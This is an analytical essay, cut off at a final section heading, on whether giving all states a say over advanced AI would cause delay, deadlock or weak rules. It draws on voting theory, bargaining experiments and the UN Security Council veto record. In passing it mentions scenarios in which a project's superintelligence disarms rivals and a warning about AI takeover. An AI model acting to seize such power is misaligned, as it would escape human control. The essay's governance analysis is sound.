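# Deadlock, vetoes and weak compromises as costs of giving all of humanity a say over advanced AI

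## Who would share in governing advanced AI, and what is the objection to including everyone?

The governance of advanced AI concerns who decides how companies and governments build and use the most capable AI systems. Advanced AI means AI that can do most of the work people do, or do it better than they can. Superintelligence means AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field. Some people who work on the question want every country to share in the decisions. Others would rather trust one nation or a group of democracies, because they think a process open to everyone would move slowly, stall on vetoes, weaken its own rules or come under the control of the wrong people.

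This dispute matters more for advanced AI than for other technologies, mainly because AI may speed up its own development. AI companies already report that their systems speed up their research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the term software-driven intelligence explosion for the case where this feedback keeps accelerating progress without more computing power or human researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues take that possibility seriously in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

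Much of the thinking about how AI would affect political power comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), Forethought philosopher William MacAskill defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than human experts. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) starts from the first project to build AGI. The builders must decide what values and instructions to give the AI, and the obvious arrangement leaves that decision, and every later revision, to the project's governing board. If the AI then quickly develops into superintelligence, the project could become too powerful for anyone outside to check. It might automate nearly the whole economy, rapidly raise an army, disarm its rivals without bloodshed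 and stop anyone else from building similar AI. The board would then effectively be a world government.

Each step of that argument could fail. It assumes that the builders can make the AI behave as they intend (align it). It also assumes an intelligence explosion that is fast, long and concentrated in one project, and researchers have no agreed way to measure how close one is. Tasks that AI cannot yet do may slow overall progress, however efficient AI becomes at the rest. Rival states could threaten war, or withhold parts needed for chip-making, until the leader handed over a copy of its AI. Forethought itself lists "not much" among the possible consequences of AGI. These doubts weaken the argument, but nobody can rule the scenario out on present evidence, so it matters who sits on the board.

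Who shares in governing advanced AI matters more if the result would last. People in the field call this lock-in, a choice of rulers or values that later generations can no longer reverse. MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, finds the term hard to define usefully because it focuses entirely on whether anyone could escape. He prefers to speak of effects that could easily have gone otherwise and would persist for a good part of civilisation's lifetime. AGI-enforced institutions or a global concentration of power could produce such effects, though in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* he says he is not very confident that either will come about.

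### One nation, some democracies, or everyone

Under control by one nation, a single government runs the decisive project or holds authority over the companies that do. In most of this writing, the realistic candidate is the United States. Private development also tends to leave power with one nation, although MacAskill treats it as a separate option. The home government has far more force than any company, can watch what the company is doing and can take it over once the stakes become clear.

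A democratic coalition is a limited group of democratic states that governs advanced AI and decides who else may join. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for one. MacAskill's version would give the United States 52 per cent of the votes.

Humanity-wide governance gives a share in the decisions to all states, or to all people through some form of representation, and these two approaches can distribute power very differently. Forethought estimates that with one vote per country, about a hundred small countries would each have at least a hundred times the voting power per person of the United States. With one vote per person, a country could win control by increasing its population, if AI made it possible to raise people very fast or to create digital people who counted as citizens.

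### How a body reaches a decision

A good part of the objection to including everyone is really an objection to particular voting rules.

Under consensus, a decision passes if no member present formally objects. The World Trade Organization (WTO) works this way, so any one of its 166 members can block a decision. In February 2024, 126 of them asked to add to WTO law an agreement on easing investment that would bind only the countries that joined it. India objected, largely because it wanted older business settled first, and the request failed. *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making* (Van den Bossche, 2025) describes this case and points out that WTO rules allow a vote when consensus fails. Members have hardly ever held one in thirty years.

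A veto is one member's power to stop a decision that the others want. Consensus gives every member a veto. On the UN Security Council, five of the fifteen members have one: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. A resolution on a matter of substance needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from any of these five. A permanent member that dislikes a resolution but does not want to block it can abstain, according to the United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required*.

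A simple majority is more than half the votes. The UN General Assembly, where each state has one vote, uses it for ordinary questions. A qualified majority is a required share above one half. In the Council of the European Union, where national ministers vote on EU laws, most laws need the support of 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. At least four states must oppose a law to block it, according to the Council's *Qualified majority*, so three large countries cannot do it alone.

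Weighted voting gives members different numbers of votes. At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, votes roughly follow the size of a country's economy, and the United States holds 16.49 per cent. Most decisions of the IMF's Board of Governors need half the votes, but some important ones need 85 per cent. The other 190 members together hold only 83.51 per cent, so the United States can block those decisions even though no rule grants it a veto.

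Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, measured how much a higher voting threshold reduces a body's capacity to make decisions. She calculated the share of all possible groupings of IMF members that could pass a proposal. About half could at a threshold of 50 per cent, 26.16 per cent could at 58 per cent, and 20.48 per cent could at 60 per cent. Under unanimity, only the grouping that includes every member can pass anything, which in a body of ten members is one grouping in 1,024. The measure treats every grouping as equally likely, but diplomats bargain before they vote, so it does not predict how often members will agree.

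A low voting threshold lets a majority decide quickly, but it also lets the majority impose losses on everyone else, and a state that expects to lose can decline to join. Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, attribute the trouble with existing voting systems less to great powers or weak international law than to the difficulty of allowing efficient decisions while protecting each member's legitimate interests. The usual rules do one at the expense of the other. Compliance is a further problem, because no outside authority can force a sovereign state to follow a collective decision. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* builds this constraint into its model and finds that unanimity is the best rule across a wide range of cases. Van den Bossche adds that, in practice, states are unlikely to obey a majority that has overridden their vital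 interests.

The harm from a failed vote depends on the default outcome, meaning what happens if nothing passes. Usually the existing state of affairs continues, and whoever likes it gains from a stalemate. The drafters of the Security Council resolution that endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran reversed this default. After a complaint of serious non-compliance, the old UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. France, Germany and the United Kingdom complained in August 2025. Mishra (2025), in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*, reported that the draft to continue the relief won four of the nine votes it needed. Russia and China disputed the Europeans' right to start the process, but they had no resolution to veto. On the American account in the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that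 Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, the sanctions would return after 27 September without further action. A world body for AI would face the same design question. If it stalled, companies might go on racing without rules, or a ban might stay in force, depending on the default its founders had chosen.

### Slow, stuck, weak or captured

Opponents of humanity-wide governance raise four objections, often together: delay, deadlock, lowest-common-denominator outcomes and capture. A governing body can have any one of these problems without the others, and the remedies differ.

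Delay means that a body reaches a decision, but late. In December 2010 the IMF's governors approved a package that would double the total of members' quotas, their financial stakes in the Fund, and shift shares between them. A linked amendment needed acceptance from three-fifths of members holding 85 per cent of the votes, according to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement*, and it entered into force only in January 2016. The doubling still went ahead. The Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* attributes the delay largely to five years of disagreement between the American executive and legislature. The episode is therefore weak evidence against inclusion, since no small country had enough votes to cause the delay.

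Deadlock means that no decision is made. On 25 April 2025 Colombia, speaking for 130 WTO members, asked to begin filling the seats on the Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes. It was the 86th such request. The proposal had not been weakened to win agreement, and the United States blocked it, as it had blocked every earlier one. Van den Bossche, who once chaired the Appellate Body and so has some stake in the matter, calls this an abuse of consensus. The consensus rule was still under dispute in July 2026, when the South Centre's *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* (2026) sorted members' submissions into four groups by what each would do to the rule.

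A lowest-common-denominator outcome is an agreement no stronger than its least willing member accepts. The UN General Assembly comes close to showing how this can happen without deadlock, because it passes resolutions easily but they are not binding. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal survey that draws heavily on conversations with language models, attributes this to powerful states, which foresaw that the majority would often outvote them and made sure that the resolutions would not bind anyone. The weakness lies more in the Assembly's powers than in the wording of any one resolution, but reluctant members still limited how strong the outcomes could be.

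Capture means that a public body comes to serve a government, company or faction instead of its stated purpose. The World Bank, where votes mostly follow shares of capital, normally decides by majority and seldom needs a formal vote. Developing countries still complain that its lending favours nations on good terms with its creditors. The complaint doesn't prove capture, but if it is right, the Bank has been captured even though it makes decisions easily, and removing vetoes would not fix that.

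### MacAskill's comparison

In a January 2026 note, MacAskill defines an international AGI project as one that several governments sponsor and meaningfully oversee, and he focuses on a coalition of democracies that includes the United States. He thinks this coalition would be more feasible than a UN project, less likely to involve concessions to authoritarian countries, and less exposed to stalemate in the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action. He also thinks it would have less legitimacy and a lower chance of including China, which could lead to racing or conflict.

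The strongest objection is about feasibility. A global democracy would require the United States to give up a great deal of power, and its government has openly rejected global control of AI. Forethought worries that pushing for one could prevent any kind of multilateral project and leave the United States to act alone.

The evidence on authoritarianism is thinner. *AGI and World Government* cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of respondents approved of rule by a strong leader or the army, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join a coalition. These answers are about government at home and don't show how the same people, or the officials who represent them, would vote on a world AI board. The 31 per cent figure is also worrying.

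Forethought also plays down what a coalition gives up. It argues that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight powers of ten, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only about one more. The arithmetic is correct, but it settles little, because the second step looks small only when people are counted in powers of ten. If they are counted one at a time, the second step is much larger, since it adds the last seven billion people.

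A UN-led project need not run through the Security Council, where vetoes can cause stalemate. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which belongs to the UN system and inspects nuclear sites, has a 35-member board that decides most matters by majority. But if the agency finds a breach and reports it to the Security Council, a veto can still block action there.

MacAskill's table also lists slowness as a drawback of his own proposal. A coalition is more bureaucratic than a project run by the United States alone, and he warns that this could mean falling behind competitors or blundering into a takeover by AI. Speed alone would favor the American project, but he prefers a coalition because he fears a single country controlling superintelligence, and expects partners to insist on checks and balances out of fear of one another.

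He calls this a "tentative view", and his main hesitations are that the regime would be so unusual, might decide badly and might concentrate power. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) presents the work as closer to work in progress than Forethought's usual publications, on a line of research that Forethought does not currently plan to pursue. He concedes that his list of founding members, nine rich democracies, is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but argues that it may be the only feasible way to get any meaningful international say over AGI.

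## Why would more members with vetoes produce deadlock or weaker rules, and do tests bear this out?

MacAskill accepts an unrepresentative group of founders partly because he expects a body with more vetoes to stall. Economists and political scientists developed most of the reasoning behind that expectation between the 1960s and the 1980s, with town councils, fisheries and the European Community in mind. Later researchers tested parts of it on students, trade talks and treaties. Most of the theory holds up, but it supports a narrower claim than "the more members, the less gets done".

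### What a veto protects and what it costs

*The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, examines how a self-interested person would choose a group's voting rules. Chapter 6 contains the classic statement of the trade-off between external costs and decision costs. External costs are a member's losses from other people's decisions. Decision costs are the time and haggling that agreement takes, including the value of good bargains that members fail to close. Both depend on n, the number of members who must agree before the group can act. If C(n) is the external cost and D(n) the decision cost, the best rule for a member is the n that minimizes C(n) + D(n).

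External costs fall as n, the number of people who must agree, rises. If any one resident of a town could order street repairs and bill all the taxpayers, everyone would order work on their own street, and the town would spend far too much on roads. If two residents had to agree, fewer unwelcome repairs would go ahead, and fewer still if three did. Under unanimity the external cost is zero, because no one consents to a decision that harms them.

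Decision costs rise with the number of members who must agree, and they rise very steeply near unanimity. A group that can act without some of its members can answer an exorbitant demand by turning to someone else. Under unanimity, every voter's consent is essential, so each can try to extract the whole gain from the deal. Buchanan and Tullock think that in a large group the costs of bargaining might approach infinity. Even a small step back from unanimity helps a lot. In some towns, for example, it took a fifth of the neighbouring owners to block a change in the permitted use of a piece of land. A stubborn owner there had good reason to take a fair offer, since he couldn't be sure that enough neighbours would join his protest.

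The best voting threshold depends on the decision. Buchanan and Tullock expect people to accept a threshold well short of unanimity for ordinary public business. But when a decision could strip people of their property or basic rights, the harm they can expect from others' choices stays high until almost everyone must agree, and a careful person may prefer no collective action to a rule that lets others outvote them.

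Decisions about advanced AI are more like confiscation than street repairs, because a board that controlled a decisive military technology could impose about the largest external cost imaginable on the states it outvoted. The theory therefore explains both why vetoes make agreement harder and why states would insist on having them. In a later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock describe the same problem in divided societies, where people differ too sharply to sustain the bargaining that near-unanimity requires but fear one another too much to accept anything less. They advise doing fewer things collectively, and doing those in the smallest unit that contains the spillover. That unit may be a town for schools, but it may be the whole world for a technology whose misuse in one country could harm every other. Doing less collectively could also mean leaving superintelligence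 to whoever builds it first.

Buchanan and Tullock assume that people choosing a voting rule don't know which side of future votes they will be on, and so weigh the harm of being outvoted fairly against the effort of reaching agreement. This assumption fits states less well than citizens. The American government already knows that many of the leading AI companies are on its territory and that a world body's rules would fall heavily on them, so it has reason to want a veto for itself and majority rule for everyone else.

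### Ten states voting on one rule

The political scientist George Tsebelis developed a theory of veto players, meaning anyone whose agreement a change requires. His models represent each player's preferred policy as a point in space and identify the changes all of them would accept. A simpler example uses a line. Suppose ten states want a common safety rule for AI companies, with strictness from 0 (no rule) to 100. One state wants 10, the next wants 20, and so on up to 100. If nothing passes, strictness stays at 0. Each state accepts any rule at least as close to its preference as 0 is, so the state that wants 10 accepts anything up to 20, and the state that wants 50 accepts anything up to 100.

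| Votes needed, out of ten | Wish of the least willing state whose vote is necessary | Strictest rule that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 9 | 20 | 40 |
| 8 | 30 | 60 |
| 7 | 40 | 80 |
| 6 | 50 | 100 |

Under unanimity nothing stricter than 20 can pass, although the average wish is 55. These figures for what can pass are maximums, and the actual rule may be weaker. If the state that wants 10 writes the draft, it will propose 10, and the others will accept that rather than have no rule. A rule of 80 passed by seven votes, however, leaves three states worse off than they would be with no rule. Those three bear what Buchanan and Tullock call an external cost, and they will probably leave if they can.

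Adding members doesn't necessarily weaken the rules. In this example, adding ninety states that want between 10 and 100 leaves the ceiling under unanimity at 20, while adding a single state that wants 5 lowers it to 10. Hovi and Sprinz, in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (2006), summarise Tsebelis's theory as saying that an extra veto player either makes policy harder to change or makes no difference, and that the room for change shrinks as the players' wishes move further apart. A body with only the United States and China as members could be as stuck as one with 193 members if those two held the extreme positions. A larger membership is more likely to include a very reluctant state, but the damage comes from that state's reluctance, and a small club can have the same problem. The effect of deadlock also depends on the default, since a ban already in force stays in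 force if talks fail.

### How small chances of a veto add up

The number of members matters more directly if members sometimes object for reasons nobody can foresee, such as an election or an unrelated quarrel. Suppose every member has a veto and independently blocks a given proposal with a probability of 2 per cent. In a body of n members, the proposal survives with probability 0.98 to the power n, which is 90 per cent for 5 members, 74 per cent for 15 and 2 per cent for 193. For the body of 193 to do as well as the body of 5, each member's chance of blocking would have to fall to about one in 1,900.

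The same arithmetic separates the effect of the veto from the effect of size. On average, about four of the 193 members would object. If the proposal could pass with up to ten objections, it would do so more than 99 per cent of the time.

The 2 per cent is not a realistic estimate, because it assumes that members object independently. States often negotiate in blocs, as when Colombia spoke for 130 WTO members. If the 193 acted as fifteen blocs, the chance of agreement would be back at 74 per cent. Objections also tend to coincide, because a proposal that offends one state usually offends its friends. If every member objected to exactly the same proposals, a body of 193 would agree 98 per cent of the time, just like a body of one. Diplomats also redraft a text until the objections go away, which weakens it. All of this puts the real chance well above 2 per cent. Holdouts would lower it, because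 the calculation gives each member the same chance of objecting however many votes a proposal needs, while Buchanan and Tullock expect people to object more readily once their vote is indispensable.

### The least willing member

In 1980 the political scientist Arild Underdal, writing about fisheries management in the north-east Atlantic, proposed what he called the law of the least ambitious program. If a rule needs the agreement of every significant party, and the parties judge it only on its own merits, they will adopt nothing beyond what the least enthusiastic party accepts. Underdal assumed that states act on the consequences they expect and care only about their own payoffs. He later added that only pivotal parties, those an agreement cannot do without, have a real veto. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for example, came into force although the United States had repudiated it.

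The first condition often holds. Hovi and Sprinz cite a database of international environmental agreements and their institutions in which 47 per cent of the formal decision rules required unanimity or consensus, as did 79 per cent of the rules members followed in practice. Governments that could vote often choose not to, which fits the history of the WTO.

Underdal accepted that the second condition can fail, because other states can argue, threaten or pay. If a rule is worth 100 to its supporters and costs the reluctant state 30, any payment between 30 and 100 leaves everyone better off. In the 1980s the European Community negotiated limits on pollution from large combustion plants under unanimity, and the United Kingdom was the least willing member. The others compensated the states that had sided with Britain until it stood alone, and then Britain made concessions. A government can also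 give way on AI safety rules in return for something it wants more, such as access to chips. Both methods bring back the haggling, since a state that expects to be compensated has reason to exaggerate its reluctance. They may also fail where a state fears for its survival, because it is hard to name a sum that would make up for that risk.

Changing the voting rule ended a deadlock in another European case. Talks on catalytic converters for small cars stalled in the late 1980s under unanimity, because enough governments were reluctant to act. Once the rule changed to majority voting, the members agreed on an ambitious standard.

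Hovi and Sprinz's most useful objection is that unanimity favours whatever is already in place, which may be the stricter option. In 1996 and 1997 a group of governments led by the United Kingdom wanted to curb the powers of the European Court of Justice, but they needed every member's consent and did not get it. Under CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, both banning trade in a species and lifting the ban take two-thirds of the votes, so a little over a third can keep a ban in place. Vetoes in a world AI body would make safety rules hard both to adopt and to repeal. Someone who worries mainly about a future government gutting the rules has some reason to like vetoes.

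The protection has a drawback in a field that moves fast. When circumstances change and an old policy stops making sense, it survives as long as a single member still prefers it, and the members may have given up the power to act alone. Fritz Scharpf, who studied German federalism and the European Community in the 1980s, called this the joint-decision trap. If developers learned to build dangerous systems with much less computing power, a ceiling on the computing power used to train AI could be outdated within a few years, yet one member could keep it in place.

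Even the order of votes can matter. Suppose two states have vetoes, one wants a rule of strictness 20 and the other wants 30, and both prefer either rule to none. If they vote on 30 first, the milder state rejects it, knowing that the stricter one will then accept 20 over nothing. If they vote on 20 first, the stricter state rejects it and gets 30. So Underdal's law is a tendency that can fail even when everyone has a veto. Hovi and Sprinz argue from a few cases and simple models, and they don't estimate how often it fails.

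### Does a wider treaty have to be a shallower one?

Underdal's law is about states that veto, but the economist Scott Barrett reached a similarly gloomy result by studying states that stay outside an agreement and still enjoy its benefits. In a simplified version of this kind of model, each state can take a safety measure that costs it 10 and gives every state a benefit of 3. Three states acting together would each lose, paying 10 to receive 9. Four would each gain, because they receive 12, and none of them leaves because the other three would then give up. A group of five falls apart, because any member can quit, save 10 and lose only 3 while the other four carry on. The group therefore settles at four members, whether the world has ten states or two hundred.

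*Modesty Pays* (Finus, 2004) reports that such models generally find only small coalitions to be stable, and that these achieve little. A treaty must ask less of each member to attract more of them, hence the phrase "broad but shallow". Finus also notes that some real environmental agreements have more members and more success than the models predict. How far ahead states look may partly explain the gap. *Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation* (2009) finds that an efficient treaty that includes everyone can hold together if states give enough weight to the future. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* allows a small coalition to grow large over time, but still finds a choice between narrow, deep agreements that last and broad, shallow ones that don't.

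A different reply is that the trade-off comes from assuming that everyone takes on the same duty. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, starts from a model by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom. In his simplified version, eleven states are ranked from most to least cooperative and choose one policy for all by majority vote. If all eleven join, they get the policy that the sixth state wants. If only the first five join, they get the third state's policy, which is much stricter, so leaving out the less cooperative states deepens the agreement.

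Gilligan then lets a treaty set different duties for different states. In his example, five states harm their neighbours, for instance by polluting a shared sea. Without a treaty, four of them would emit 1 unit each and the fifth 2, for a total of 6. One of the four drafts a treaty that takes effect only if every invited state accepts. When all five join, the drafter emits 0.51, its three allies 0.11 each and the reluctant fifth state 1.34, or about 2.2 in total. When the four leave the fifth state out, the drafter emits 0.47, its allies 0.33 each and the fifth state still 2, or about 3.5 in total. The allies emit a third as much under the wider treaty as under the narrower one because they get the fifth state's reduction in return.

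This is a serious answer to the idea that broader agreements must be shallower, but it depends on some favorable assumptions. Gilligan's reluctant state would prefer to stay out and free-ride. It signs because no treaty takes effect until every invited state has accepted, so a refusal only prolongs the status quo. Real treaties usually need many ratifications but not all of them, and Gilligan acknowledges that this limits the model. The model also leaves out delay, because bargaining ends in the first round. Negotiating separate deals for each state takes time too. In *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, Thompson and Verdier weigh a single agreement, which gives some states better terms than they need, against tailored agreements, which multiply the work of negotiating.

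AI governance involves both kinds of decision. States could easily take on different duties to report training runs, admit inspectors or pay for safety research, much as they accept different limits on emissions. But if one international project built a superintelligence, its members would have to agree on one set of instructions for it, and any influence a reluctant member had over those instructions would affect everyone. Gilligan gives European monetary union as a case where a single policy is unavoidable, and in that case governments did argue over whether to let a hard core of states go ahead without the rest. By his logic, the case for a narrow membership is strongest for a joint AGI project and much weaker for a treaty on safety standards.

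Writers on real treaties also disagree. Victor (2006), in *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change*, thinks Underdal's law is rightly pessimistic and concludes that the way to avoid the problem is to include fewer countries and choose them carefully. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, call the dilemma too simple and probably misleading, because depth has several dimensions, including how specific an agreement is. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that the trade-off exists when a group of countries first makes a trade deal, because large groups start with more varied wishes, but expect it to be absent from later deals that follow up on the first. That distinction would matter for AI, where nearly all deals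 are still first deals.

### Students dividing twenty pounds

None of this shows that people with a veto become harder to satisfy. They might agree more readily, to avoid being the one who blocks the deal. Miller and Vanberg tested this in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining* (2013) with 48 students at Oxford. Groups of three had £20 to divide. In each round, every student proposed a split and voted on all three proposals, and then a random draw picked the one that counted. If it failed, the money shrank by a tenth and the group tried again. Half of the students needed two votes out of three to pass a proposal, and the other half needed all three. Each student played fifteen games, with newly drawn partners each time.

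Standard theory predicts immediate agreement under either rule. A student who turns down an offer can expect, on average, a third of the remaining £18, which is £6 or 30 per cent of the original sum. The proposer should therefore offer 30 per cent to one partner and nothing to the other under majority rule, and 30 per cent to both under unanimity.

In the experiment, 87 per cent of first-round proposals passed under majority rule and 70 per cent under unanimity. Some of that gap arises because three yes votes are harder to get than two. But students with a veto were also tougher, rejecting offers at the predicted level 64 per cent of the time, against 48 per cent for students without one. For more generous offers the rule made no difference. Miller and Vanberg's explanation is that a student who refuses an offer under majority rule may get nothing in the next round, while a veto removes that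 danger. The evidence is fairly thin, because the difference in passage rates is only just significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and Miller and Vanberg say their test may overstate its significance by treating repeated votes as independent.

The protection that Buchanan and Tullock predicted also appeared. Under unanimity, almost every proposal gave each student at least 30 per cent. Under majority rule, about half of the first proposals were equal splits, but the students learned, and in the last ten games more than three-quarters of proposals left one person with nothing. Delays cost little. A failed first round cost the group £2, so first-round failures cost on average about 60p under unanimity and 26p under majority rule. Someone choosing between the rules beforehand might well pay an extra 34p out of £20 to avoid a good chance of going home with only the £4 participation fee.

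That comparison depends on how much harm delay does, and with AI the harm might be enormous. *Legislative bargaining with costly communication* reports an experiment closer to the AI case, in which every second of discussion raised the chance that the game would end before anyone could make a proposal, leaving the players with fixed payments worth less in total than a deal. Groups under unanimity still talked longer. This result should worry anyone who thinks a race to superintelligence might end the negotiations for good.

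Buchanan and Tullock also guessed that unanimity would do more damage in larger groups. Miller and Vanberg (2014) tested this in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*. Larger groups failed more often, and unanimity caused more delay than majority rule in groups of both sizes. Miller and Vanberg had expected unanimity to add more delay in the larger groups than in the smaller ones, but it did not. They also describe an earlier experiment by Kagel and colleagues in which only one of the three players had a veto. That player got a larger share, and the group again lost money through delay. A permanent seat with a veto in a world AI body would probably have similar effects.

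*Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*, which covers bargaining over gains that may grow, cites a proof by Eraslan and Merlo that majority rule is prone to produce agreements too soon. Suppose three people can divide £20 today or £27 tomorrow, and each can expect £9 from waiting. Under majority rule, today's proposer can give one partner £9, keep £11 and leave the third person with nothing. The proposer gains and the partner is no worse off, so they can settle today, although waiting would add £7 to the total. Under unanimity, the proposer would have to give each of the others £9 and would keep only £2, so the proposer waits. In AI governance, waiting a year might make it much clearer whether a system is safe, and a veto could then be worth having because it could stop a majority from acting too soon.

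Miller and Vanberg's experiment, in which students divided money, can show that a veto by itself makes some people tougher, because it held everything else equal, which nobody can do with governments. It can't show how large the effect is among diplomats. The students could not talk, did not know who their partners were and answered to nobody at home, and the money had a fixed and obvious value. Governments meet repeatedly and can trade one issue against another, which should make agreement easier. They also need approval from parliaments and often disagree about whether a proposal produces any gain at all, which should make agreement harder. Two differences seem especially important for AI. No proposal in the experiment could leave a student with less than nothing, so it measured the cost of deciding with the worst external costs removed. Delay also hurt all three students equally, whereas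 a government whose companies are ahead may gain by prolonging the talks. The experiment left no room for that kind of stalling, so it may understate the damage a veto can do.

### Real negotiations

The European Union looks like a natural place to test this on states, because it has changed its voting rules and its membership several times. Häge, in *The Duration of Multilateral Negotiations in the Council of the European Union*, uses the length of talks to measure how well a body can respond when circumstances change. His simulation of coalition-building predicts how that length changes when there are more negotiators, when their wishes differ in other ways, or when they are less patient. These predictions are hard to check against Europe's history, because changes in membership and voting rules tended to come together. Spain and Portugal joined in 1986, and the Single European Act extended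 majority voting the following year. The enlargements of 2004 and 2007 came shortly before the Lisbon Treaty extended it again. A simple before-and-after comparison therefore mixes the delay from extra members with the speed from fewer vetoes, and vetoes were dropped partly because more members were coming. Gilligan observes that European cooperation deepened while membership grew, which is evidence against the view that wide bodies must be weak. But Europe gave up many of its vetoes along the way, so its record gives little reassurance about a wide body that keeps them.

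Trade talks give a more direct measure. Moser and Rose, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* (2012), timed the negotiation of 88 regional trade agreements between 1988 and 2009. Their statistical model estimated how each factor changed the chance that unfinished talks would conclude at a given moment. Talks lasted longer when more countries took part and when the countries came from different regions. A global body would have both disadvantages. However, the results are evidence of delay and reveal little about deadlock, because the sample includes only agreements that countries reached. The WTO's Doha round, which had been running for over a decade when Moser and Rose wrote, prompted their question, but a sample of regional deals can't show how often worldwide rounds fail outright. The data also can't separate the effect of the number of countries from the effect of their vetoes,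 since each country had to consent to join an agreement.

The length of negotiations depends on more than the number of parties. Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, studied 168 multilateral agreements and found that whether a nonstate actor made the first proposal affected how long they took to negotiate. Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, found that in a random sample of agreements on different subjects, those without an end date had taken twice as long to negotiate as short-term ones. States may put end dates on agreements about easier subjects, so the end date need not be the cause. But it makes sense that governments bargain harder over terms they will have to live with permanently.

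For advanced AI, this may be a bigger obstacle than the number of seats, because people worry that the first arrangement will lock in. An agreement that lapsed after five years unless its members renewed it would probably be quicker to negotiate. But under consensus, it would give an advantage to the state that liked it least, which could end the agreement by refusing to renew it.

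## What does the Security Council's veto record show?

The students in Miller and Vanberg's experiment had little to lose from a bad vote, but the UN Security Council votes on war and peace. Five governments have held vetoes there since 1946, and MacAskill has the Council in mind when he warns that a UN project could stall.

### The bargain of 1945

Article 27 of the UN Charter gives the Security Council's permanent members a veto, except on procedural matters, which any nine of the fifteen members can settle. In another exception, which matters for AI, a member that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council tries to settle it peacefully. This exception doesn't extend to sanctions or military force, so a permanent member can veto any punishment of itself.

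The great powers would not have joined the UN without the veto. Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin agreed the voting formula at Yalta in February 1945, and smaller states tried to narrow it at the San Francisco conference that spring. Australia proposed removing the veto from peaceful settlement and lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions. The four governments sponsoring the conference (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China) argued that nobody could expect a permanent member to act on a decision about war that it had opposed. Tom Connally, a senator in the American delegation, tore up a copy of the draft Charter to show delegates what defeating the veto would mean. The smaller states accepted the veto because the alternative was a UN without the countries whose armies were large enough to enforce its decisions.

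### Who has used it

*Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) gives totals up to 7 April 2026.

| Permanent member | Before 1990 | Since 1990 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union / Russia | 114 | 42 | 156 |
| United States | 67 | 27 | 94 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| China | 3 | 19 | 22 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| All five | 232 | 88 | 320 |

Russia has since cast at least two more vetoes and China at least one. The 320 vetoes blocked 265 proposals, because permanent members sometimes veto the same draft. Over the same period the Council adopted more than 2,800 resolutions.

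Which countries used the veto changed with the balance of votes. The Soviet Union, usually outnumbered in the early Council, cast all but ten of its vetoes before 1970, and 51 of them blocked countries from joining the UN. *Security Council*, the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's list of UN vetoes, includes five against Italy alone. The deadlock over membership ended in December 1955 with a package deal that admitted sixteen countries, including Italy. Underdal's law leaves out this kind of trade between issues. The United States cast no vetoes before 1970, then 21 in the 1970s and 46 in the 1980s, many of them about Israel or southern Africa. Britain and France last used theirs in December 1989.

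Only China, Russia and the United States have cast vetoes since 1990. A club of those three, each with a veto, could have blocked all the same drafts, so the record is poor evidence that including more countries causes deadlock. Vetoes have also become more frequent while the rules and the number of members stayed the same. Leaving aside the choice of a Secretary-General, permanent members blocked nine proposals on the Library's list in the 1990s, 14 in the 2000s, 22 in the 2010s and another 22 between 2020 and September 2025. Worsening relations between the three powers are the obvious explanation for the increase.

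Some recent votes were lopsided. In June 2025 all ten elected members sponsored a draft resolution demanding a permanent ceasefire in Gaza. It won 14 of the 15 votes, but the United States vetoed it, according to UN Geneva's *US vetoes Security Council resolution demanding permanent ceasefire in Gaza* (2025). A similar draft that September also won 14 votes. On 17 September 2026 an American draft to keep a panel of experts monitoring sanctions on Iran won 11 votes, but Russia and China vetoed it.

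The votes on Western Sahara on 30 October 2026 show how much the default outcome matters when the Security Council can't agree. According to *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (Lederer, 2026), an American draft would have endorsed Moroccan sovereignty and closed the UN's peacekeeping mission the following April. It won 11 votes, but Russia vetoed it. A Russian draft to extend the mission for a year then got three votes in favour, one against and 11 abstentions. The 35-year-old mission's mandate ran out the next day, although both drafts would have kept the peacekeepers for at least six more months.

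### Vetoes that nobody casts

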